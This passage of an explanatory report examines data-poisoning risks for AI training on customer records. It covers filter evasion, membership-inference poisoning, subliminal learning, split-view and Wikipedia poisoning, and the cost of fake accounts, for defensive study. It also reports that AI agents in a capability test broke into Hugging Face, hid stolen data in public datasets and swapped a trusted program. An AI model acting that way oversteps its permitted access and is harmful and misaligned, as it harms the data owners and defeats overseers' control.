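5. They copied private data and moved some of it through public datasets. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

Hugging Face checked where datasets could load their rows from, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that the check covered only addresses elsewhere on the internet, so it missed files on the machine itself.

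Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which says that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test. They also read some technical records of searches. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the figure of five covers only customers' content. The agents also read an internal database and downloaded private source code.

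Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. According to OpenAI, however, the agents wrote to public datasets to pass commands to the machines they controlled and to store stolen data. They also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the proposal was closed without being accepted. The two accounts are compatible if "tampering" means changing records or software that other people rely on. The agents had the access to do some of this, but apparently did not because they only wanted the test solutions.

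This is strong evidence that a dataset can let an intruder in, since the victim and the company that ran the agents agree on the main events. We can infer little from it about how often this happens. The attackers were unusually capable and persistent, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed.

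The malicious dataset attacked the program that opened it, not a model trained on it, so it wasn't poisoning in the usual sense. But a company that trains on customers' files takes a similar risk, because its software has to open files from strangers, often on machines with credentials for everybody else's data. Plain chat text is probably less dangerous than a complicated file format, which gives the software more instructions to follow. The company can reduce the risk by opening uploads on an isolated machine that holds no useful credentials.

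### Credentials that permit writing

The key stolen in the Cursor breach was read-only, but other leaked credentials also permit writing. In November 2023, Lanyado's team at the security firm Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for Hugging Face credentials that people had left in public (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). They found 1,681 that still worked, and 655 of them permitted writing. Some gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

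The team also had write access to the account where Meta published its Llama models, and demonstrated this by creating a model repository there called "test". Meta, Google, Microsoft and other organisations revoked their exposed credentials on the day Lasso reported them. Lasso sells security products, but its count of working credentials is probably more reliable than an estimate of harm would be, because it is easy to check whether a credential works.

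People were still leaving such credentials in public in 2026. Besides the 14 from July, OpenAI's agents had found six in May during unrelated training and used them to create a repository.

Write access to the stored data helps a poisoner a lot, because it lets them change the chatbot's answers, the reviewers' corrections and everybody else's ratings. Hillel and colleagues, for instance, planted false facts far more successfully when they could write them directly into the training data than when they could submit only prompts and ratings.

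#### Why a small edit is easy to miss

Suppose a company stores a million chats of 10 kilobytes each as separate files, and logs every request to read or write them. A thief who copies them all leaves a million log entries and sends 10 gigabytes out of the company's network. Somebody may notice this at the time, or at least be able to find it later. According to noze, for instance, Hugging Face used records of its network traffic to rule out a bulk copy of its internal database.

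A poisoner who changes 250 of the chats leaves 250 write entries in the log and uploads about 2.5 megabytes. The company's cleaning programs may rewrite thousands of files a day, so these entries don't stand out, especially if the poisoner uses one of those programs' credentials. A log entry usually shows which file changed, when, and whose credential was used, but not which words changed.

The company needs the old file to see what changed. Some storage services can keep the previous version whenever a file changes, a feature called versioning. Without it, the new file replaces the old one, and the company has the original only if a backup contains it. Versioning helps only if somebody compares the versions and the stolen credential doesn't permit deleting the old ones. Stored fingerprints can also reveal an edit, as long as the poisoner can't replace them too.

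Small thefts can be hard to notice as well. The agents at Hugging Face disguised their traffic so well that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Investigators found the rest after working out how the agents had encoded them.

During the same incident, agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's internal software store to replace a trusted program from the related test, CyberGym, with their own under the same name. Anyone who later requested the trusted program could have received theirs. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anybody had run the agents' program. The file wasn't training data, and the agents used a flaw instead of a credential with write permission, but the substitution shows that a file's contents can change while its name stays the same.

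Credentials with write access to models and datasets are known to leak. Neither Lanyado nor OpenAI describes anyone using leaked credentials to poison a training set, but this is only mildly reassuring because a careful edit would leave little evidence.

### Poisoning that makes a model reveal its data

Someone who can add records to a training set can also learn more about the records already in it, without access to the storage. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this mainly with membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The answer can reveal something that isn't in the record. If the model was trained only on records from participants in a medical trial, for example, finding that someone's record was among them may reveal a diagnosis.

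Suppose a clinic's program predicts whether a patient is at high or low risk by taking a majority vote among the five most similar patients in its records. An attacker wants to know whether those records include Anna, whose record is marked "high". The attacker adds four copies of Anna's record, two marked "high" and two marked "low", and a fifth, slightly different record marked "low", then asks the program about Anna.

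- If Anna's real record is there, the five closest records are hers and the four exact copies. Three of them say "high", so the program answers "high".
- If it isn't there, the five closest records are all the attacker's. Three of them say "low", so the program answers "low".

The attacker has arranged the vote so that Anna's record breaks the tie, so the answer is certain to expose her as long as nobody else in the records is that similar to her.

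Neural networks don't take such votes, but a similar trick works. Tramèr and colleagues trained models to recognise what small pictures show, and added copies of a target picture with the wrong label. These copies teach the model that the picture shows something else. If the original is also in the training set, it pulls the model back towards the right answer. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence that it showed a ship changed as follows:

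| Copies with the wrong label | Original in the training set | Original not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% to 100% | 99.98% to 100% |
| 16 | 0.4% to 28.5% | 0% to 2.4% |

Without poison, the model's confidence falls in almost the same range whether or not it trained on the original, so the attacker can't tell which happened. With 16 mislabeled copies, any confidence above 2.4% shows that the model trained on the original. Correctly labeled copies would not have worked, because the model would have been confident either way.

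Across 250 target pictures, adding eight wrong copies of each raised the share of training pictures that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, with false alarms for one in a thousand of the other pictures. Eight copies make up about 0.03% of the training set. The wrong copies made the biggest difference to ordinary pictures, which had been the safest. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, four wrong copies of each raised the share identified from 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 43%.

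#### Secrets in language models

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a language model on text in which they had planted a secret six-digit number. An attacker who had added 64 poisoned sentences needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. Random guessing would typically take about half a million tries.

The paper measures such leaks by their exposure, in bits:

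exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(guesses needed)

With a million possible numbers, the model leaked about 6.8 bits without poisoning and 12.1 bits with it, out of a possible 19.9. Each leaked bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs to find the right number.

It's less clear how well this would work on a large commercial chatbot. The picture models went through their training data 100 times, while large language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have less chance to memorise it. The attack on the picture models also relied on the model's exact confidence, which chatbots usually don't show customers. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's more recent experiment, the poisoned language model leaked its prompt, not other people's training records.

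#### Encryption doesn't prevent this

Two hospitals might train a model together using secure multi-party computation, so that neither sees the other's records. Tramèr and colleagues simulated such a collaboration using pictures, giving a dishonest partner half of the training set and letting it mislabel all of its pictures as one class. This poisoning made it easier to tell which pictures the honest partner had contributed. When the attack identified half of them, it wrongly flagged 3% of the pictures that weren't in the training set, compared with 24% without poisoning. The dishonest partner followed the protocol exactly and only chose bad data, so the encryption couldn't detect the attack.

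Differential privacy, which CITADEL++ uses, would prevent the targeted attack. It caps each record's influence and adds noise, and it works even when other records are poisoned. Tramèr and colleagues tried the cap without the noise. A moderate cap made poisoning much less useful but left most of the ordinary leakage. A very strict cap removed nearly all of the ordinary leakage but cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the remaining leakage.

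### What a poisoner can learn from stolen data

A thief who copies both the raw chat log and the cleaned one can see which chats the company's filters removed. The thief could train an imitation of the filters on these examples, then reword poisoned chats until they pass it. The cleaned log alone shows how long chats usually are, what people ask about and how reviewers phrase their corrections. If the Mercor thieves learned how AI labs select and label data, as The Next Web suggested, that could help a poisoner in the same way.

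This is plausible, but the experiments described so far don't measure how much it helps. In the closest comparison, Tramèr and colleagues tested attackers who had only a picture similar to the target. With four poisoned copies, these attackers succeeded more than 60% as often as attackers who had the original. So having the exact target helped, but a similar picture was often enough.

Poisoning can also make up for missing knowledge. The usual membership attack trained 128 comparison models to learn what confidence to expect for each picture. Attackers who added 16 poisoned copies of each target could do nearly as well with one confidence cut-off for all pictures. This suggests that some poisoners would gain little from stealing the data first. But Tramèr and colleagues let their attackers add anything they liked, and eight copies of one picture with the same wrong label are not hard to spot.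 Stolen data would be more useful to an attacker who has to get past a filter.

Knowledge about a company's checks can also be wrong. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, most of them already had the correct answers to their test tasks. They kept going because they had read in ExploitGym's public paper and code that they also had to find the answers in the intended way. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check this, so the extra work gained them nothing. A poisoner who studies last year's filters could make a similar mistake, so a company that discovers a theft has good reason to change its filters before it collects more data.

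## Can poisoned customer records be picked out by inspection?

Inspection can remove many of the crudely poisoned records from a training set. The usual approach, data sanitisation, is to remove suspicious records and train on the rest. Inspection works less well against an attacker who knows how the records are checked, and it fails when a false record reads exactly like one an honest customer might have written.

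### The usual checks

Suppose a health app trains a chatbot on what its customers write about their medicines. One customer reports that a common allergy pill took away their sense of taste for two months. The company can check this record in several ways before training.

Format rules are the easiest check to run. A program discards records that are too short, in the wrong language or full of symbols. This removes a lot of junk, but a well-formed false sentence can still pass. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested such rules on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed faulty text and code to programs that collect training data. Three people checked a sample of the code by hand and found defects in 66.5% of it. One piece of code, for instance, saved a blank value whenever there was data to save. A public cleaning pipeline still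 accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked code that it accepted, 65.2% was defective, so the cleaning barely reduced the share of defective code.

The pipelines for ordinary text removed more, though not because of the errors. Most of the text they rejected broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation broke that rule even more often. One pipeline accepted 91.9% of a different set of nonsense pages when their paragraphs ended in a full stop, and 16.4% when they didn't.

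Duplicate removal finds records that share long stretches of text and keeps one from each group. It works well against somebody who pastes the same lie 250 times. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 179 saved pages from one website that generated nonsense for crawlers contained only 55 different documents. But Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its saved pages were different. A customer can also avoid duplication by asking any chatbot to reword a lie.

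Outlier detection turns each record into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs in it, so a program can measure how far apart two records are. It then removes the records that are far from the others. The report about the allergy pill might stand out because few people mention taste when they write about allergies.

The company can also compare new records with a subset it trusts, such as 5,000 medical histories that doctors have checked. Words or claims that are much more common in the new records than in the trusted ones should be examined more closely. But the trusted subset has to be free of poison, and it's only useful for things that occur in it. If a side effect affects one patient in 100,000, a set of 5,000 histories probably won't contain a case.

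Finally, people or a language model can read the records. People are slow and expensive, so a company with millions of records can only have them read a sample. Language models can read everything, but they may be worse at spotting bad records. The three people who checked Poison Fountain's output agreed almost perfectly about which documents were defective, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16 to 0.57 for agreement with the people's verdicts.

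### A lie and a rare truth

The report of a side effect from the allergy pill may be true, since the first sign of a rare side effect can be a handful of odd reports. It may also be a lie from someone at a rival manufacturer who wants the chatbot to warn people off the pill. If the liar and an honest customer type the same sentence, a filter that checks only the text must keep both reports or remove both, however good it is.

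The company can't check this customer's report, because nobody measured their sense of taste. Counting the reports helps a little. If one customer in 100,000 has this side effect, 10 million records will contain about 100 true reports, and a liar who adds 250 false ones brings the total to 350. Somebody who knew the true rate would notice the excess, but the rate may be unknown for a newly suspected side effect.

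Ratings contain even less to inspect, because two customers can sincerely give the same answer opposite ratings. Honest customers also paste in half a document, play characters, type nonsense to see what happens, or ask the same question over and over, so an outlier filter will flag many of them.

What counts as normal also changes. If a newspaper reports that the pill affects taste, hundreds of customers may mention it in the same week, which looks much like an organised campaign. Isaac and Reno warn that checks for outliers and shifts in the data may not distinguish natural drift from poisoning. They still recommend these checks because an alert can start an investigation, and outliers that keep coming from the same few people may signal an attack.

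### Ten million records, 250 of them poisoned

Poisoned records can be so rare that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean ones. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If 250 of 10 million records are poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will flag about 238 poisoned records and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 420 is right. The other 12 or so poisoned records stay in the training set.

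The next table shows what happens with other error rates.

| Poisoned records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged | Clean records flagged | Poisoned records flagged | Flags that are right | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100,000 | 238 | 1 in 420 | 12 or 13 |
| 99% | 1% | 100,000 | 248 | 1 in 405 | 2 or 3 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 238 | 1 in 43 | 12 or 13 |
| 95% | 0.001% | 100 | 238 | 7 in 10 | 12 or 13 |
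| 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 125 | 1 in 81 | 125 |
| 5% | 5% | 500,000 | 12 or 13 | 1 in 40,000 | 237 or 238 |

A higher catch rate hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, because there are 40,000 clean records for every poisoned one. A lower false alarm rate helps much more. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned records could wrongly flag only about one clean record in 42,000 if half of its flags are to be correct. The filter in the last row is no better than removing records at random.

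If a reviewer spends one minute on each flagged record, 100,000 records take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. The company could instead delete everything the filter flags and lose 1% of its data. But the filter picks out unusual records, so that 1% would include many of the rare cases, such as true reports of a lost sense of taste.

A second filter could check the records flagged by the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 1,000 clean records and 226 poisoned ones would remain flagged, so more than 1 flag in 6 would be right. In practice, both filters will often wrongly flag the same unusual but clean records, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

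An attacker can get past a filter by sending more poisoned records. If the filter catches 95% of them, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to send about 5,000, which takes more effort and is easier to notice. But that number is right only if every poisoned record has the same 5% chance of passing. An attacker who finds one wording that passes can send variations of it, and most of them may get through.

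### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much difference this kind of preparation makes. They studied simple models that sort items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and tried to get poison past five outlier filters. The filters measured:

- how far a record is from the average of its class
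- the same distance, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the record
- how poorly a combination of the most common patterns in the data reproduces the record
- how far the record is from its fifth-nearest neighbour

Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it.

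The first of the attack's two ideas was to put the poisoned records close together. If six of them are almost identical, each one has five near neighbours and passes the last filter, even if the group is far from everything else. Clusters also tend to get past the filters based on model fit and common patterns, because the model and the patterns adapt to the cluster.

The second idea was for the two filters that use class averages. A small amount of poison can't move those averages very far, so the attacker treats each filter's limit as fixed and searches for the most harmful records within it.

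Attacks designed to get past filters raised error from 3% to 24% on a set of emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried were not designed with filters in mind, and the filters stopped them all. A filter tested only against the older attacks would therefore have looked far safer than it was.

The attacker had advantages that few customers have, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training method and the test questions. The models were also much simpler than a chatbot. Nobody read the poisoned records, and a human reviewer might have noticed something wrong, because the models worked with word counts and a poisoned set of counts might not have matched any sensible sentence.

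Human reviewers can also miss poisoned pictures, because Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 that these can have correct labels. As Cinà and colleagues describe the method, an attacker who wants a model to classify one photo of a dog as a parrot starts with a photo of a parrot. The attacker changes its pixels slightly until the model's internal description of it closely matches that of the dog photo. A reviewer sees a parrot labelled "parrot" and approves it. The model learns to associate this description with "parrot", and later classifies the dog as a parrot too.

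The attack works only if the company doesn't change the part of the model that produces the descriptions when it trains the rest. If training changes that part too, the two descriptions become less alike and the attack fails.

### Harmless-looking data that passes on a trait

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which goes roughly like this:

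1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as the panda.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and keep 10,000 answers that contain only numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" on these answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about pandas.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the panda more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

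The effect can be large. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher had been told to favour Donald Trump mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary student. Yet when van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored only 0.53 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50.

One explanation comes from a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, as described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). The theorem states that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. Egan and colleagues therefore look for the trait in the changes to the student's weights rather than in the data.

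Subliminal learning is also fragile. In the replication, some traits spread much better than others, chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers did, and the model Ministral 8B hardly acquired them. Training on numbers from teacher models with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers even made Qwen less likely to name those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the model, and only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers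 left them out. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

A customer would find this hard to exploit. The teacher and student may be similar enough if the company trains a new version of its chatbot's model on the chatbot's logged answers. But the customer would first have to tell the chatbot to love pandas, and that instruction would normally be in the same log. A contractor who supplies finished answers could leave the instruction out.

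#### A version that works between different models

Researchers at first saw little transfer of traits between different models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, did carry a trait from one type of model to another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack that also does this. They told Google's Gemma 3 to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer about 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a language model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked short and useful.

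They trained other models on these answers and tested several filters, including one that counted unusually common words and one that used a language model as a judge. In the main tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poison, even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Without that information, the judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers but 7.8% of a clean set. The poison had already been through a similar judge, which helps explain the difference.

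Paraphrasing didn't reliably help either. After training on the pro-Catholic set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data, 66% when the fully informed judge had filtered the set, and 44% when another model had paraphrased every answer. The judge did detect some faint traces, and removed a British-sounding list of things people forget to buy for a party because it included "bin liners".

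This is the strongest recent evidence against relying on inspection, but it applies better to a dishonest supplier than to a customer, because the attacker wrote all of the answers and most of the tests used an entirely poisoned dataset. Draganov and colleagues also found that success depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike with the backdoors in the previous experiments. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. If this holds at a larger scale, 250 poisoned records among 10 million would have no effect.

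### Filters against less elaborate poison

Poisoned records can also pass inspection when the attacker has made less effort to hide them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes to a training set and wants the finished model to reveal other people's questions. The attacker submits an ordinary maths question with its answer, then a second exchange in which someone asks for a question on the same topic, such as matrices, and the response repeats the first question. Neither exchange contains anything false or harmful, but a model trained on enough of these pairs becomes more likely to answer such requests with other customers' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, one model revealed 8.84% of the questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%.

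Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on training sets of this kind, which by default had 100 poisoned records and 5,040 clean ones. The best filter reached an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines the share of poison that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × (share caught × share of flags right) ÷ (share caught + share of flags right)

A filter that caught 38 of the 100 poisoned records and raised 62 false alarms would score 0.38. Furukawa and Oprea designed the attack to extract as much data as possible, not to evade particular filters, so an attacker who also worked on evasion might get even more poisoned records past them.

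Another common idea is to remove text that a language model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried this on poisoned training examples for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught only 2.8% of the poisoned examples, because they were easier to predict than the clean ones.

The same study also treated examples as suspicious if a partly trained model fitted them badly. This method ranked the poisoned examples as the least suspicious almost every time, on all three datasets. A company that removed the best-fitting examples instead would have caught nearly all of the poison, but only if it had known in advance to look at that end of the ranking. The study compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. A real training set contains many greetings and stock phrases that also fit very well, and a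 reversed filter would flag these too.

Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned data, from attacks known to work on models, through public filters and cleaning pipelines, along with the clean originals. The share that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions. They didn't test the private systems of large AI companies, which may be better.

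### The case for inspection

Some filters work very well. The filters that failed against *Phantom Transfer* caught an ordinary backdoor triggered by the word "BadMagick". Counting words caught all of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, and the language model caught all of them with 6% false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training sets that contain more than one kind of data, such as pictures with text. In each of 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught at least 90% of the poison, while three rival filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. Its usefulness for a set of 10 million records would also depend on how many false alarms it raises.

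Poison may also be visible because it has to differ from normal data to change the model. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the differences smaller, but the poison then has less effect. A backdoor needs many examples that share a trigger, which gives the company a pattern to search for. The 100,000 clean records in the worked example are odd in many different ways, while the 238 poisoned ones might all contain the same strange phrase. A program that groups the flagged records by shared phrases could find the poisoned ones much faster than a person reading one record a minute.

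Most customers also don't know which filters a company uses, and they can't test poisoned records on its training data the way Koh and colleagues' attacker could. A company that runs several checks and keeps the details secret can reasonably expect to stop most crude attempts.

The company can't assume that the catch rates from published tests will hold against a skilled attacker, because few of those tests include an attacker who knows the filter and tries to get around it. The arguments about triggers and strange phrases also don't apply to the report about the allergy pill, which has no trigger and contains only ordinary words. To judge it, the company would need information from outside the record, such as a pharmacy's confirmation that the customer had bought the pill.

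## Does knowing where a record came from show that it can be trusted?

If a pharmacy confirms that a customer bought the allergy pill, the customer's report of a lost sense of taste becomes somewhat more believable. The customer probably exists and probably had the pill at home, but the pharmacy can't confirm that they lost their sense of taste.

The confirmation is part of the report's provenance, meaning information about where it came from and what has happened to it since. Provenance can support three different claims: that nobody has changed the report since a certain moment, that a particular account or device sent it, and that it is true. Companies have very good tools for detecting changes and weaker ones for identifying senders:

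- A hash is the kind of short fingerprint described earlier. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
- A digital signature also involves a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with a matching public key can check it. If a thief copies the secret key, the thief's signatures will be valid too.
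- In device attestation, a key built into a device signs a statement about its hardware and software. It can show that step counts came from a genuine fitness watch, but the watch will also count steps if its owner straps it to a dog.
- An identity check links an account to a phone number, bank card or passport, usually once, when the customer signs up.

| Tool | Does it show that the record is unaltered? | What does it show about the sender? | Does it show that the record is true? |
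|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if the original hash is safe | Nothing | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, since the moment of signing | Somebody with the secret key signed it | No |
| Device attestation | Only if the device signs the record too | A genuine device with known software sent it | No, though it makes some readings harder to invent |
| Identity check | No | A certain person, or someone with their documents, opened the account | No, though a known person has more to lose by lying |

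### Web pages that changed after somebody listed them

Hashes can fix a serious weakness in public datasets. The image collection LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. It doesn't contain the pictures, so anyone training on them has to download them, perhaps years after the list was published.

By the time a company downloads the pictures from a list of web addresses, some of the websites' domain names have expired. Anyone can buy such a name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The company then gets the new owner's pictures instead of the ones that the people who made the list saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning and calculates that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

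To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought expired domains from ten of them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of a picture. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it mislabelled a chosen image in 60% of cases.

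They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. Only one domain in the smaller dataset looked suspicious, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

The remedy is to publish a hash of each picture along with its address. The downloading program computes the hash of what it receives and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. Six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. It stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards many good pictures, because websites often resize and recompress them. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Some hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches.

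### When the first version is already malicious

The remedy works only if the pictures were harmless when somebody first computed their hashes. In Carlini and colleagues' other attack, on Wikipedia, the data is already corrupted when it is first copied. Many language models are trained on the snapshots that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The site copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a certain page and insert a lie shortly before. An editor may remove the lie within the hour, but the snapshot will still contain it.

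A hash of this snapshot would be useless against the attack, because it would match for everyone who downloaded the file, even though the file contains the false text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although they expected bans and editing limits to prevent anything on that scale. They proposed that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. This would remove about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% if Wikipedia waited only five minutes.

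Customer data is more like the Wikipedia snapshot than the list of pictures, because a malicious customer's lie is already in the chat when it arrives. A company could also hold new chats for a month before training on them, which would give it time to find and close fraudulent accounts. However, nobody reads private chats the way Wikipedia's thousands of volunteers read each other's edits.

### One person with many accounts

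Some defences depend on counting customers. A company might believe a side effect is real once a hundred accounts have reported it, or use at most ten records from each account. Neither rule works if one person controls all the accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argued in 2002 that it is practically impossible to prevent without a central authority that certifies identities. A computer at the other end of a connection is only a source of messages. The only direct way for two of them to prove that they are different is to do something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur showed why such tests fail in a large system:

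- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest participant. If a cheap phone needs a minute to solve one, an attacker with a machine 1,000 times as fast can pass for 1,000 phones.
- Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. If customers sign up whenever they like, a single cheap phone can solve one puzzle after another and open 1,440 accounts in a day.
- Recommendations don't help either. If any three existing members can vouch for a new one, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can add as many more as they like.

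Douceur was writing about networks of equal computers with no central authority. An AI company is in a better position because it can act as that authority and require a phone number, a bank card or a device with a built-in key. It then relies on whoever issued them. A key inside a phone, for instance, is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's procedures. An attacker can also buy phone numbers and phones, so the protection depends largely on their price.

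#### The price of an account

The University of Cambridge tracks what vendors charge to get a new account past a text-message check on more than 500 platforms. According to its *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price between July 2024 and July 2025 was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

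If a company uses at most ten records per account, these prices give a rough cost for the poisoning experiments described earlier:

| Poisoned records | Accounts needed | UK | US | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (gibberish after a trigger) | 25 | $2.50 | $6.50 | $123 |
| 2,500 (a faint backdoor in an agent) | 250 | $25 | $65 | $1,233 |
| 500,000 (a strong backdoor in an agent) | 50,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 | $246,500 |

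The real costs would be higher than these prices, which cover only the text message. An attacker also needs internet addresses that don't look suspicious and time to write the chats. Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, one vendor's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. An AI company's sign-up checks may also be stricter than the average platform's. But even at ten times the US price, the accounts for 250 records would cost only $65, so a phone check is a weak obstacle to a small attack.

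AI companies already face large networks of fake accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted to copy the model's abilities, not to poison it. One service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once, mixed their traffic with that of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

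Anthropic traced the accounts. Some shared payment methods or sent similar prompts with coordinated timing, and it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. This is encouraging, but the campaigns were enormous, averaging nearly 700 exchanges per account, and someone who sends ten chats from each of 25 accounts leaves much less of a pattern. However, much of this traffic may have been useless for poisoning because it went through Anthropic's programming interface and other companies' cloud platforms, and AI companies often don't train on data from business channels.

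#### Accounts with a good history

A company could give less weight to new accounts and more to customers who have sent sensible feedback for years. Attackers would then have to behave well for years, or take over an account that already has a good history. A stolen password may be enough, since the history stays with the account when somebody else starts using it.

The company may notice if the thief logs in from an unfamiliar device. But if the thief gets malicious software onto the customer's own phone, the messages come from the usual phone and internet address. Device attestation may then correctly confirm that the phone is genuine. If the company later traces the poisoned records to the account, it will find an innocent customer.

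Attackers can also buy accounts with a history. The University of Cambridge researchers found small vendors who resell existing accounts or build them up by hand, although the researchers' index covers only the price of verifying new accounts. Buyers of expired domains similarly get the trust that the previous owners earned.

Provenance is more useful once the company has found a poisoned record. If it knows which account sent the record, it can pull everything else from that account, look for other accounts with the same bank card or device, and retrain without their records. Without this information, it has to search the whole training set again.

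### Checking a number that nobody may see

Stricter identity checks make fake accounts more expensive to create, but they leave the company with phone numbers and copies of passports that thieves may steal. Some companies design their systems so that they never see an individual customer's data. This leaves less to steal, but it also means the company can't use a filter to inspect each customer's data.

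One way to do this is secure aggregation, in which the company learns the sum of its customers' values but none of the separate values. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, start from a simple version. Suppose a navigation company wants the average speed of three cars. It uses two servers run by different organisations. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,009, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Each car splits its speed into two shares that add up to it, and sends one to each server:

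| Car | Speed in km/h | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 742 | 327 |
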